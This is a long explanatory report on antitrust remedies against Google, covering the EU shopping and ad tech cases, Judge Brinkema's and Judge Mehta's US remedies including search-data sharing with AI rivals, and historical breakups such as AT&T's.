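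The award was the largest in a Swedish competition case but only about a quarter of the claim, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Did Google's 2017 'fix' Actually Fix Anything?*. It also covers losses from before 2017, so it does not measure what the remedy failed to prevent. PYMNTS reports that Google plans to appeal. In another case that summer, Google told a tribunal that it had ended the conduct the Commission condemned.

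The European Commission never formally found that Google had disobeyed the 2017 order. Instead, on 23 July 2026, it fined Google €460 million for favouring its own services in search rankings, which the Digital Markets Act has prohibited Google from doing since March 2024. In its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026), the Commission notes that Google made no further changes to its compliance measures in the year after the ban took effect. McSherry's point that the Commission would have acted is therefore much weaker now.

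The Commission asked whether Google offered a separate service within its search results, whether other companies offered something similar there, and whether Google treated its own service better. *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission found nine services that met this test. They include product ads, flights, hotels, sports results and a solitaire game that Google programmed itself.

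Google had 60 days to comply. It was already testing new displays, and the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) described those for free shopping, hotel and flight results as "substantial progress". The Commission was still assessing the changes to shopping ads and Google's plans for AI-generated answers, and does not seem to have reached a verdict on either by early December 2026.

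Treating comparison sites equally can also disadvantage other businesses. In the *Joint Industry Statement* (2026), published by the European railway association CER, industry groups warn that Google's proposed changes could favour intermediaries over companies that sell directly. If Google gives more space to booking sites, for example, a hotel's own website may move further down the page.

### How a web page sells its advertising space

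Google also runs the auctions in advertising technology, but there it works for both buyers and sellers. When someone opens a news article, software sells the space for each ad in a fraction of a second. The page first contacts the publisher's ad server, such as Google's DFP, which selects the ad to show. The ad server requests offers from one or more exchanges. An exchange, such as Google's AdX, passes the request to the tools that advertisers use to buy ads, collects their bids and returns the best one. The ad server then chooses among the exchanges' offers.

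AdX charges publishers about a fifth of what the space sells for. DFP had 91% of the market for publisher ad servers, according to PPC Land (2026). In April 2025, Leonie Brinkema, a federal judge in Virginia, found that Google had unlawfully monopolised both markets and tied the two products together.

The tie worked because many advertisers bought through Google Ads, which sent most of its bids through AdX, and publishers needed DFP to receive AdX's live bids. A publisher that switched to another ad server would have lost much of that demand.

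Google also gave AdX advantages inside the auction. Suppose a publisher wants at least $1.50 for a thousand views of an ad. The best bid on a rival exchange is $2.40. An advertiser on AdX would pay up to $3.00 but bids $2.30, hoping to pay less.

| How the auction works | Winner | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone submits a sealed bid at the same time | Rival exchange | $2.40 |
| AdX has a "first look" | AdX | $1.50 |
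| AdX has a "last look" | AdX | $2.41 |

With a first look, AdX can buy the space before other exchanges bid, so its advertiser may pay only the publisher's minimum. With a last look, AdX sees the best competing bid before making its own. In this example, the last look earns the publisher a cent more, but the rival exchange loses a sale it would otherwise have won. If this keeps happening, the rival's advertisers have good reason to move to AdX, and the publisher eventually has fewer exchanges competing for its space.

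A publisher could respond by setting a higher minimum for AdX, say $2.80. The advertiser on AdX would then have to pay $2.80 or lose to the rival's $2.40. Google ended this practice in 2019 with its unified pricing rules, which required publishers to set the same minimum for AdX as for other exchanges.

### What the French commitments achieved

France's competition authority had already dealt with some of this conduct in June 2021, when it fined Google €220 million and accepted three-year commitments. Google promised to give rival exchanges better access to auction data and to make its ad server work better with their technology.

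At the American remedies trial in 2025, a French competitor of Google testified that these commitments had no effect. According to *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies* (Montoya, 2026), the plaintiffs also argued that Google had violated remedies imposed in other countries, but Judge Brinkema gave this argument little weight.

Later findings are consistent with the competitor's testimony, although it is not a measurement and the witness had an interest in stronger remedies. In September 2025, the European Commission concluded that Google had abused its position in advertising technology from 2014 to 2025, a period that includes all three years of the French commitments. Google also kept its unified pricing rules until December 2025, after those commitments had ended. Comparing French publishers' revenue with that of publishers elsewhere would provide better evidence, although it would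 miss the effect of any changes Google made worldwide.

### Why Judge Brinkema refused to order a sale

The Justice Department and a group of states wanted Google to sell AdX within twelve months and publish the code DFP uses to pick the winning ad. If competition had not returned after three years, Google would also have had to sell the rest of DFP. On 2 September 2026, Judge Brinkema rejected all three proposals and accepted most of the conduct rules the two sides had suggested. In her opinion, unsealed on 16 September, she wrote that a sale was "neither realistic nor needed", as quoted in TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*.

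One of her concerns was that nobody had committed to buying AdX. Microsoft, an obvious candidate, would face its own antitrust review. Other companies had told the court that they were interested but needed to examine the business first. Montoya objects that companies normally examine a business before committing to buy it, so one can't tell much from the lack of a firm offer about whether a sale would succeed.

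Delay was a better reason against a sale, because a sale could take three to five years and the market might look very different by then. At closing arguments, Judge Brinkema had said that rules of conduct could take effect during an appeal but a sale probably could not, according to Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing*. She expected enforcement of such rules to begin within a year. But this reasoning applies to almost any large technology company willing to appeal, so it would leave little room for forced sales in other cases.

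She also worried about small publishers, which use DFP for free and could suffer if a breakup disrupted it. The Justice Department had proposed a fund to help publishers pay for switching, but they would still have had to do the work of moving to a new system.

Judge Brinkema also considered AI, which she thought could "threaten the stability and growth" of advertising on ordinary websites, although she acknowledged that it was less advanced there than in online search. Judge Mehta had used similar reasoning when he declined to make Google sell Chrome. But AI could shrink the advertising market without making it more competitive. If people read AI answers instead of news sites, publishers will have fewer views to sell, and Google may still control how they sell them. Jay Friedman, an advertising executive who testified for the government, told AdExchanger that Brinkema had given too little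 weight to the harm that Google's own AI search does to publishers.

The judge also had legal reasons. She agreed with Google that courts do not order sales to remedy unlawful tying, and she held that a structural remedy is not meant to guarantee that a company will never have an incentive to break the law again.

The trial produced evidence that the changes were technically possible. Google had studied shutting down AdX and publishing DFP's auction code, according to PPC Land (2026). A software expert estimated that publishing the code would take about two years. But the fact that Google studied these changes does not show that they would work for thousands of publishers, and two years is a long time in this market.

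### What Google has to do instead

Google must now let publishers use its products separately. AdX has to send live bids to rival ad servers, so a publisher can leave DFP without losing AdX's advertisers. DFP must work with other exchanges as well as it works with AdX. Both must also connect to Prebid, free software that publishers use to collect bids from several exchanges at once.

Google Ads must not favour AdX over other exchanges when it bids, although it can still choose AdX to meet an advertiser's goals for return on spending. Publishers can again set different minimum prices for different bidders, and Google must not bring back first look or last look. The duties last six years, as Google had proposed. A monitor and a technical committee will check that Google complies.

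Some of these rules only stop Google from reversing changes it had already made, such as removing the unified pricing rules. The requirement to provide live bids to rival ad servers is more important because it addresses the main reason publishers stay with DFP. With this rule, the court answered Friedman's question about how a publisher could use another ad server and still reach Google's advertisers.

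In its press release, *Department of Justice Again Wins Substantial Relief Against Google* (2026), the US Department of Justice called the ruling a significant victory. It said its trial team had pushed Google into a series of concessions, including promises to disclose how its auctions work and to give competitors new data and technical support. It also welcomed the judge's conclusion, which Google had disputed, that a remedy should aim to end an unlawful monopoly.

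Before the ruling, the US Department of Justice had been much less confident in rules of conduct. In its post-trial brief, it warned that such rules would require Google to act against its own incentives and turn the court and the plaintiffs into "ad tech bureaucrats". Both statements served the department's interests at the time, but the earlier warning describes a real problem. An exchange can disadvantage a rival by sending its bids slightly late or leaving out useful information, and outsiders may struggle to tell this from an ordinary technical fault.

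Montoya considers the duties a good first step but thinks too much is missing. The judge rejected almost all the proposed protections against retaliation. She also exempted DV360, the tool large advertisers use, from the duties to share data and work with rival products. Six years may also be too short, because Google and its competitors need time to build the new connections before publishers can use them.

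At least one rival exchange is optimistic. PubMatic, which competes with AdX and is suing Google for damages, said it expected the duties to create a level playing field. The lawsuit gives PubMatic little reason to overstate the duties' benefits, but it also has investors who want to hear that business will improve.

The clearest sign of success would be publishers leaving DFP while still selling space to Google's advertisers. Other signs would be a lower AdX fee and a larger share of Google Ads spending going to other exchanges. Google's advertising revenue from other companies' sites and apps is a less useful measure, because it had already fallen by 4% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, before the order, as fewer people visited those sites.

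### What remains undecided

The duties could not take effect until the court issued a final judgment. Judge Brinkema gave the two sides until 2 October 2026 to submit a joint draft, with competing versions of any clauses they disputed. The court does not seem to have issued a final judgment by early December, and appeals usually have to wait for one. Google has said since 2025 that it will appeal the finding that it broke the law. The Justice Department has left open an appeal over the refusal to order a sale, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*.

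The European Commission could still reach a different result. When it fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025, it said selling part of the advertising business appeared to be the only effective way to end Google's conflict of interest. It doubted that rules of conduct would work, because Google had repeatedly changed its practices to avoid detection while keeping their effects. Google challenged the decision in the EU's General Court and in November 2025 offered changes much like those Judge Brinkema later ordered.

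The Commission extended its review of that offer in March 2026 and was still working on it in September, according to The Next Web's *Brussels said only a breakup would fix Google's ad tech*. By then, several complainants privately no longer expected a sale. Google runs its advertising tools as one worldwide system, so the Commission would have to either split off a European part or force a sale that also affected the United States. The US government has also threatened tariffs over European action against American technology companies.

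The head of the Commission's competition department has acknowledged that such a sale would be very difficult and politically contested. *Google's US adtech win gives EU new remedy headache* (Crofts, 2026) reports that the Commission says its process is independent of the American case. The Commission does not seem to have announced a remedy by early December 2026, fifteen months after the fine.

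## Can shared search data open the market to AI rivals?

Judge Brinkema told Google to connect its advertising products to its rivals' products. In the search case, Judge Mehta also ordered Google to give competitors part of the data behind its search engine, and let AI companies apply for it. New limits on Google's contracts have applied since February 2026. But by early December no competitor seemed to have received any data, and both sides had appealed.

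### How chatbots entered a case about search engines

On 5 August 2024, Mehta found that Google had unlawfully maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads shown with search results. Google had paid Apple, Mozilla, Android phone makers and mobile carriers to make its search engine the default, under contracts that shut rivals out. Most partners renewed without seriously considering another search engine.

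By the time of the remedy hearings in spring 2025, many people were asking AI chatbots their questions instead of using search engines. Fortune (2025) reported that Mehta heard from executives at OpenAI, Perplexity, Apple and Google.

A chatbot's model is trained on text collected before its release, so its training data doesn't cover yesterday's news. To answer a question about that news, the chatbot sends a query to a search engine and writes an answer from the results, which engineers call grounding. An AI company can therefore compete with Google to answer people's questions and still need a search engine, its own or someone else's.

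Mehta issued his main opinion on remedies on 2 September 2025 and the final judgment on 5 December. In the *Memorandum Opinion* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) that accompanied the judgment, he wrote that the remedies had become as much about preventing Google from extending its dominance to AI as about competition between search engines.

### One-year deals

The judgment of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia still lets Google pay to be the default, but each deal must end within a year, and Google can't make payment for one placement depend on another. For example, Google can pay Samsung to put Google's AI assistant, Gemini, on a phone, but it can't withhold the money because Samsung also installs ChatGPT. Apple could keep Google as the default in Safari, choose another search engine for private browsing, and still collect Google's payment for the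 default.

Google wanted looser rules for its AI products. It asked to be allowed to license Maps or YouTube only to phone makers that also distributed Gemini, and argued that it had no market power in AI assistants. Mehta refused, because Google could then have repeated with Gemini what it had done with search. He also turned down longer contracts that partners could leave each year, since competitors know when to bid if a contract has a fixed end date.

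Sharma (2026), in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*, expects the contract limits to do little to help rivals win because Google can outbid everyone else, as Mehta accepted. Holding the auction every year will not change the result much if the richest bidder stays the same. Sharma is an economist whose research on these remedies received money from a Google competitor, but this argument does not depend on who paid for it.

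Shortly after the judgment, Apple signed a multi-year deal to build Gemini into Siri. The one-year limit may not cover such a deal, because the limit applies to distributing AI products that Google itself offers, and Siri is an Apple product.

### What a competitor would receive

| | What Google must supply | Main limits | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index information | The address of every web page in its index, with duplicates marked, a spam score, and the dates Google first saw and last visited the page | No page contents or rankings | Marginal cost |
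| User data | Data from American users' searches that Google uses for two of its models | At least two deliveries; no algorithms or trained language models | Marginal cost |
| Search results | Ranked results in real time for queries from American users | At most 40% of the competitor's US queries in the first year, then less | No worse than other customers pay |
| Search ads | Text ads to show with the results | Only for the user who made the query | No worse than other customers pay |

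Marginal cost here means what it costs Google to supply one more company.

The index information would help a competitor decide which pages to fetch. Suppose a start-up can afford to fetch one in ten of the pages Google covers. With Google's list, it could skip duplicates and spam and spend its money on other pages. It would still have to fetch those pages itself and work out how to rank them.

The user data would help competitors rank results. The two models, Glue and RankEmbed, help Google order its own. If most people who search for an obscure error message skip three results and click the fourth, a competitor with that record knows which page to put first. An AI company with few searches of its own should gain more from this data than Bing, for which Allcott and colleagues estimated a slight improvement.

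Old search records are less useful, especially for news and shopping. The judgment guarantees only two deliveries of data in six years and lets the court decide the final number. Sharma argues that fresh data is one of the conditions for the remedy to work.

A competitor can't quickly build a good search engine from data alone, so Google must also syndicate its results, supplying them for the competitor to show as part of its own service. Mehta described this as a bridge. An AI company that handles 100 million American queries a year could use Google's results for 40 million of them in the first year, and could choose which ones. It might answer common questions from its own index and use Google's results for rare ones. The share it may take from Google then falls over five years, at a pace the court has yet to set, so that the company has to build its own search engine.

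Google wanted to keep its usual restrictions on how customers display its search results. An OpenAI witness had said that the company was not trying to recreate Google's page of ten blue links, and Mehta agreed that such restrictions would produce copies of Google. AI companies may therefore rework the results into answers, subject only to the loosest terms in Google's existing contracts, but they may not use the results to train their models.

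Another limit, which could matter more to AI companies, is that Google only has to supply results for queries from human users. The judgment excludes "synthetic queries" without defining them. A chatbot often turns one question into several searches that the user never typed. If those searches count as synthetic, syndication will help a chatbot much less than it helps an ordinary search engine.

### Which AI companies qualify

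Only a "qualified competitor" can get the data, results or ads. Companies that offer an AI product in the United States can apply if one of the product's main functions is to answer questions on a wide range of topics from public information. That covers ChatGPT but not a program that only makes pictures. Mehta rejected the government's proposed definition, which covered any product using generative AI, because it would also have put the AI functions in Gmail and Google Photos under the order.

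An applicant must meet data security standards, accept regular audits and pose no risk to US national security. It must also show a plan to invest and compete "in or with" the markets for search or search ads. Mehta added the words "or with" himself, so a company whose chatbot competes with search engines could qualify without running a search engine.

He named OpenAI, Microsoft and DuckDuckGo as companies that should have no difficulty renewing their status. Every qualified competitor must renew each year. Google had asked for this requirement because it worried that a company might present a convincing plan, collect the data and then drop the plan. For the same reason, competitors may not sell or share the data without permission. But they may use it to serve people outside the United States, which Google had opposed.

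Applicants also have to trust that their plans will not reach Google. Some of the states wanted to keep the plans even from Google's outside lawyers, while Google wanted those lawyers to see them automatically. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2026) of 29 May gives Google access only if it believes in good faith that it needs the information to decide whether to object.

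### Why Google keeps Chrome and can still pay Apple

Mehta refused to order a sale of Chrome partly because lawful conduct had also kept Google dominant. He allowed Google's payments to phone makers, carriers and browser companies because these companies depend on the money, some of them heavily, and he expected a ban to hurt them and their customers.

He also showed restraint because of chatbots. In September 2025, he thought well-funded AI companies were better placed to challenge Google than almost any traditional search company had been in decades. Sharma disagrees and doubts that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic will weaken Google much without help. Google has built AI answers into its search page, has far more search data, and remains the default on most phones.

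Mehta's position is coherent, but it relies heavily on a prediction about AI companies. He thought they were strong enough that he didn't need to force a sale or ban payments, but still weak enough to need Google's data. Both may be true of a company with a popular chatbot and a poor search index. If AI companies turn out to need the default position on phones more than they need data, he ordered the wrong remedy.

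He rejected the payment ban only "for now". The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre in Washington, notes that nobody knows when he might reconsider it, because of the appeals and because he has not settled the conditions for doing so.

### Google's objections

Google says that sharing user data threatens people's privacy, and Mehta expects the data to contain highly sensitive information about individuals even after Google has applied safeguards. He therefore requires the government to choose those safeguards before Google shares anything, and requires competitors to accept audits and a licence.

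Privacy safeguards may protect users but make the data less useful. Unlike a search for "weather Boston", a search for a rare disease and a small town might identify the person who made it. Small competitors also have the least data of their own on rare searches. If the safeguards remove most of these searches, Google could comply fully and its competitors would gain very little.

Google also objects to giving away the product of its own investment. The judgment exempts its algorithms, ranking signals and trained language models from sharing. But Google argues that nobody could undo the effects of sharing the rest if it won its appeal, according to MLex's *Google files reply supporting partial stay of US search monopoly suit ruling* (2026). This is a good argument for waiting, since a competitor that has built the data into its ranking system cannot take it back out. But waiting also lets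 Google keep an advantage it gained partly by breaking the law. Public Knowledge (2026), a non-profit that supports the remedies, opposed Google's arguments for delay and stressed that the remedies are important for competition in AI.

Google's third objection is that AI products were not part of the case the government won. Mehta replied that an order may cover conduct of the same type as the violation, and cited the Microsoft judgment, which applied to new technologies that worked like the ones Microsoft had obstructed. His reasoning clearly supports the contract rules, because tying Gemini to Maps would closely resemble what Google did with search.

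Whether AI companies should receive Google's data is less clear, since the data is meant to repair harm to competition in search. But the Microsoft judgment, which an appeals court upheld, also helped makers of server software, who were outside the original dispute.

### What had happened by December 2026

Google did not ask the court to pause the contract limits, according to PYMNTS. The limits took effect on 3 February 2026, and later that month Google told the government that it believed it was complying. The US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs’ First Status Report on Google’s Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026) adds that the government had obtained one recent contract between Google and an unnamed company and was checking it.

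In January, Google asked Mehta to suspend the duties to share data and to syndicate results and ads. He refused on 7 May because those duties were still months from having any effect, so Google could not yet show that they would harm it. The government must give 45 days' notice before any competitor gets access, and Google can then ask again (MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026)). No part of the judgment is on hold, but the sharing and syndication duties, which matter most to AI companies, have hardly begun.

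The technical committee that helps write the licences and safeguards started work only at the end of March. In May, the government expected the first competitors to get access in "late fall 2026 or early winter 2027 at the earliest". User data could take longer, because Google has up to six months to put the safeguards in place after the government chooses them. In August, the two sides were still discussing legal protection for the committee's staff, according to the US Department of Justice.

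Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that in October Google told the court the government was trying to impose unreasonable measures that went beyond the remedies order. By early December, there was no public sign that any company had qualified to receive data or had received any.

The judgment expires in February 2032. Mehta had allowed a year for setting up the committee, so some delay was planned. He also made each syndication licence last five years from the day it is signed, even if it runs past 2032. Google had wanted the licences to end with the judgment, which would have rewarded it for negotiating slowly. The user data has no such protection, so each month of delay shortens the time competitors have to receive it.

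AI companies may get similar data in Europe, where the EU told Google in July 2026 to share search data with them (ABC News' *EU forces Google to share search data and open Android* (2026)).

### The two appeals

Google wants the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, to overturn the finding that it broke the law. It says it won its default deals through "competition on the merits", according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). If the court agrees, the remedies will be thrown out too.

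In its appeal, the government asked the court in July 2026 to reverse the decision that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). In October, the states asked for a ban on Google paying for default status, arguing that it would otherwise remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (quoted in Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*).

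The states can draw on Mehta's own reasoning. When Google complained that the syndication terms would reduce its expected revenue, he answered that this revenue came from its illegal conduct. But he objected to a payment ban because of the harm to Apple, Mozilla and others, and that harm does not depend on how Google earned the money.

A ban on paying for default placement could help competitors more than shared data would. Changing defaults has moved far more users than any other remedy regulators have tried in search. But Apple might choose Google without being paid, because most Apple customers prefer it. Google would then remain the default and save billions of dollars.

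Both sides asked for oral argument as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. As of 5 December, there was no public sign that the court had set a date.

### What would count as success?

The number of qualified competitors will be the first figure available, but it could mislead, as the number of bidders for Google's shopping box did. The share of its American queries that each competitor answers from its own index would be more informative. Access to Google's results is helping competitors become independent if that share rises as the limit on their use of those results falls, but not if they leave the market or their answers get worse.

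Google's share of searches will be harder to measure than it used to be. Common estimates count the visits that search engines send to websites, so they miss questions that a chatbot answers without the user clicking a link. A useful figure would count questions put to both chatbots and search engines, and separate Google's AI answers from those of other companies.

The growth of chatbots, rather than the shared data, could explain a fall in Google's share. A comparison with Europe would not settle the matter, since Google must share data there too. It might be better to compare different searches on the same competitor's service. The shared data comes from American users, so it should improve the results of searches for plumbers in Denver more than for plumbers in Toronto. If both improve equally, the data is probably not the reason.

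Google's default contracts will provide evidence sooner, because they now come up for renewal every year. If a phone maker gives a default position to another search engine or chatbot, that would be a clear sign of change. If Google wins every renewal but has to pay more, competitors are at least making serious bids.

Sharma would count the remedies as a success if a range of companies entered the market, such as privacy-focused search engines and AI services, even if Google remained the leader. The judgment sets a higher standard, since it can end early only if the government, the states and Google agree that it is no longer needed to restore competition in search and search advertising. If an AI company used Google's data to build a popular chatbot, that standard could still go unmet because people might keep using Google for the searches that advertisers pay for.

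## Do breakups and forced sales work better?

Judges refused to make Google sell either AdX or Chrome, and ordered rules of conduct instead. Many critics of such rules would rather separate the businesses. Their best evidence comes from the 1984 breakup of AT&T, the American telephone monopoly. Afterwards, other companies' telecommunications patents rose by much more than AT&T's fell.

No dominant digital platform has gone through a court-ordered breakup. The few forced sales that technology companies have completed involved small firms they had recently bought.

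### The case for separating businesses, and the case against

Kwoka and Valletti (2022), in *Breaking Up Firms*, object to rules of conduct because such rules require a company to act against its own interests. The Justice Department gave the same reason in the AdX case. A breakup is meant to remove that conflict.

Suppose a local telephone company can pass a call to either of two long-distance carriers. Each carrier pays it 10 cents for the connection and makes 30 cents in profit after that payment. If the local company and one carrier have the same owner, the owner earns 40 cents when its own carrier gets the call and only 10 cents when the rival does. The owner therefore gains if the rival's connections are slow or unreliable. After a split, the local company earns 10 cents either way and has no reason to favour either carrier.

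This logic applies when a breakup separates one stage of a business from the next. Such a breakup does not help much with the monopoly at the centre. The local telephone company in the example still has no competitor. Kwoka and Valletti, who want agencies to use breakups more often, accept that splitting a platform's core will probably not produce competing platforms. Unless the pieces differ substantially, network effects will tend to bring users back to a single platform.

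The cost of a breakup is hard to estimate. Kwoka and Valletti cite a study by the consultancy Bain of about forty companies that chose to split up. The one-time cost was about 1% of revenue. Forced breakups probably cost more, because companies that split voluntarily can choose businesses that are easy to separate. The figure also leaves out any losses to customers. Usman points out in *Breaking Up Big Tech* that advertising pays for free services such as search, so a company left with the users but not the advertising might have to start charging.

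A forced sale can also fail for lack of a suitable buyer or get stuck in appeals, as Judge Brinkema feared would happen with AdX.

### Free patents in 1956

The AT&T case is unusually informative because the government tried both kinds of remedy. In 1949, the Justice Department sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric, its equipment maker. AT&T and its subsidiaries, known as the Bell System, ran about 85% of local telephone facilities and bought their equipment from Western Electric, which left other manufacturers with very few customers.

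The Defense Department considered the Bell System vital to national security and lobbied against a breakup. In 1956, the government settled for a decree that kept the company whole. Bell had to license all its existing patents for free and stay out of industries other than telecommunications.

The decree freed 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all US patents then in force. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) tests whether other inventors used them by counting how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's and comparing this with citations to similar patents that Bell did not own. In the first five years, the decree increased citations to Bell's patents by 17%, or about 1,000 citations. The increase was 32% among start-ups and individual inventors but about 6% among large, older companies.

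None of this increase occurred in telecommunications equipment, the market the government had sued over. A newcomer could now use Bell's patents to make a telephone, but Bell's local companies still bought from Western Electric and would not connect anyone else's phones. In other industries, Bell did not control the customers, so free patents were enough. In the published version of the paper, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) again found a lasting increase in innovation only outside telecommunications.

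The decree was therefore valuable but did not achieve its aim, because the telephone equipment market stayed closed. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, credited the lawsuit with helping the American semiconductor industry get started.

### The breakup of 1984

The Justice Department sued again in 1974, accusing Bell's local companies of refusing to connect rival equipment and rival long-distance carriers. AT&T settled in January 1982, and on 1 January 1984 it gave up its local companies, which became seven independent regional firms. These "Baby Bells" had to give every long-distance carrier the same quality of connection, a duty called equal access. They could not make telephone equipment or carry long-distance calls between regions.

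The equipment market opened quickly. Bell's companies bought 92% of their equipment from Western Electric in 1982 and 58% in 1986. The number of American companies making telephone equipment rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987.

In *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022) used difference-in-differences to compare patenting in technologies where Bell had been active with patenting in similar technologies where it had not. The breakup increased patenting by 19% (95% confidence interval 7% to 31%), or 1,065 patents a year.

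Many people had feared that the breakup would ruin Bell Laboratories, whose researchers had invented the transistor. Bell's successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year, a fall of 24%, but the number of important patents held steady. The increase of 1,065 already accounts for this loss.

Companies can file more patents without inventing more, but research spending in the industry also jumped after the breakup, which suggests that the increase in invention was real. Watzinger and Schnitzer also found that inventors worked on a wider variety of technologies.

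The breakup thus succeeded in the market where free patents had failed. This is the closest test in the record of both remedies on one company, although they were 28 years apart. By 1984, the industry's regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), had already begun to let competitors into equipment and long-distance service, so rivals were better able to take advantage of the breakup.

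### Would equal access have been enough?

Robert Crandall, an economist at the Brookings Institution, agrees that competition increased after 1984 but thinks the breakup was unnecessary. Crandall (2001), in *The Failure of Structural Remedies in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases*, reports that AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from 90% in 1984 to 65% in 1990 and 45% in 1997. He credits the equal-access rule, and supports this with a comparison of three countries:

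| Country | Split local from long-distance service? | Equal access? | Competitors' share of long distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | 35% in 1990, six years after the breakup |
| Canada | No | Yes | 35% in 1999, under seven years after opening the market |
| United Kingdom | No | No | About 27% in 1998, some 14 years after the first rival entered |

Canada's result is good evidence that equal access can work without a breakup. But Canada opened its market eight years after the American breakup, and its new competitors included AT&T Canada and Sprint Canada, which carried the names of established American carriers. Canada's regulator also made the local companies convert their equipment quickly, which the FCC had failed to do in the United States despite years of complaints from rivals. The comparison covers only long-distance calls, not equipment, where Bell's control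 over its own purchases had mattered most.

The evidence on prices is less favourable to the breakup. Long-distance rates fell during the 1980s after allowing for inflation, but regulators had kept them high to subsidise local service and were now moving some of that cost to customers' monthly bills. After Canada opened its long-distance market in 1992, its prices fell faster than American ones, and by 1998 Canadian carriers earned less per minute than American carriers. Crandall suggests that barring the Baby Bells from offering long-distance service kept some strong competitors out of the American market.

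The breakup didn't remove the need for supervision either. For the first eight years, companies filed 35 to 40 requests a year for exceptions to the decree, and by 1993 the average pending request was about four years old. Judge Harold Greene had to decide what counted as manufacturing. When the internet arrived, it was hard to tell whether a connection was local or long-distance. Congress ended the decree in 1996. But most of these disputes were about restrictions on what the Baby Bells could sell, not the separation itself. A split with fewer restrictions would have needed less policing but would also have allowed new conflicts of interest.

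The breakup may also have hurt workers. Hafiz (2022) reports in *Rethinking Breakups* that the unionised share of the telecommunications workforce fell from 56% before the breakup to 24% by 2001. Union membership was also falling across the American economy, so the breakup was probably not the only cause.

### A century of American breakups

Crandall found 423 monopolisation cases that the government won or settled between 1890 and 1996. In 63 of them, a court dissolved an organisation or made a company give up part of its business. But 43 of the 63 involved coordination between firms, where the remedy might only mean closing a trade association, and 17 involved mergers. Only three concerned a single company that had not become dominant through mergers or collusion.

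He then looked at prices and output after the best-known cases and found little sign of improvement except after AT&T. Standard Oil's competitors were already gaining market share when the court dissolved the company in 1911. They had about 15% of the market for refined products in 1899, and by 1911 they supplied 34% of the gasoline and nearly 70% of the fuel oil. After the Supreme Court's 1948 ruling against the Hollywood studios, the largest studios had to sell their cinemas. Ticket prices then rose by 36% in ten years, while overall consumer prices rose by 20%.

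Kwoka and Valletti reply that critics of breakups keep citing Standard Oil and AT&T, two breakups that most people regard as successes. Watzinger and Schnitzer offer stronger evidence. They found that after the Standard Oil breakup, patents in oil technologies rose by 14.9% relative to patents in similar technologies (95% confidence interval 5.3% to 24.6%). Crandall looked mainly at prices and output, so he could have missed this effect.

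Crandall criticises earlier scholars for not working out what would have happened without the remedy, but he rarely does so himself. For example, television was drawing audiences away from American cinemas in the 1950s, and nobody knows what tickets would have cost if the studios had kept their theatres. The review shows that the benefits of most breakups are unproven, a weaker conclusion than the "failure" in its title. Crandall had also worked as a consultant to Microsoft, which was fighting a breakup at the time.

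His evidence that courts act late is more convincing. In 1947, the government sued United Shoe Machinery, which dominated the market for shoe-factory equipment. The court at first refused to break up the company and ordered it to sell its machines as well as lease them. Its market share fell from 85% to 62% by 1963. It had to sell part of its business in 1969, 22 years after the suit began, when the American shoe industry was shrinking.

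### The Microsoft breakup that never happened

On 7 June 2000, Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ordered Microsoft to split into two companies. One would have kept Windows, and the other would have taken Office, Internet Explorer and Microsoft's other programs. The second company would have had good reason to sell Office for rival operating systems, which might have made Windows easier to replace.

The order never took effect, because Jackson suspended it during the appeal. In June 2001, the appeals court threw it out because Jackson had held no hearing on the evidence about remedies and had discussed the case privately with reporters, and because the court had rejected some of his findings against Microsoft.

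The disappointing results of the 2002 judgment do not show that a breakup would have worked better. The Windows company would have kept its monopoly, and Office for Linux might have sold badly. The case shows only how easily an appeals court can overturn a breakup order, especially if the trial judge hasn't carefully examined the remedy.

### Two purchases that companies had to undo

Technology companies have completed a few forced sales of firms they had bought. In June 2012, Bazaarvoice, which ran customer reviews for online shops, bought PowerReviews, its closest competitor. The companies did not have to give the authorities the usual advance notice. The Justice Department sued seven months later, and in January 2014 a judge ruled that the purchase was illegal. Bazaarvoice's executives had written that the deal would eliminate their main competitor.

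Bazaarvoice sold PowerReviews to Viewpoints, a smaller review company, in July 2014. It also had to share reviews with the new owner's customers for four years, because shops wanted their reviews to appear on many websites and Bazaarvoice had the larger network. So even this simple sale needed rules of conduct to work. Viewpoints took the PowerReviews name and competed under it for years. Nobody seems to have measured whether shops paid less as a result.

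The second case was Giphy, a library of short animated images that people add to messages. Facebook, now Meta, bought it in May 2020. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) feared that Meta would restrict rival apps' access to the images, and that Britain had lost a possible competitor in online advertising. It ordered Meta to sell Giphy in November 2021. A tribunal found a procedural fault and sent the case back. The CMA ordered the sale again in October 2022.

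| | PowerReviews | Giphy |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | June 2012, about $168 million | May 2020, a reported $400 million |
| Forced sale | July 2014, $30 million | June 2023, $53 million |
| New owner | Viewpoints | Shutterstock |
| Price at the forced sale, as a share of the purchase price | 18% | 13% |

The low sale prices may have causes other than damage from the remedies. Buyers know that a company under orders to sell can't hold out for a higher price, and the original prices may have included the value of removing a competitor. Giphy had also told the CMA that people were losing interest in animated images. But a large fall in value is a warning that the business may be a weaker competitor after the sale than it was before the original purchase.

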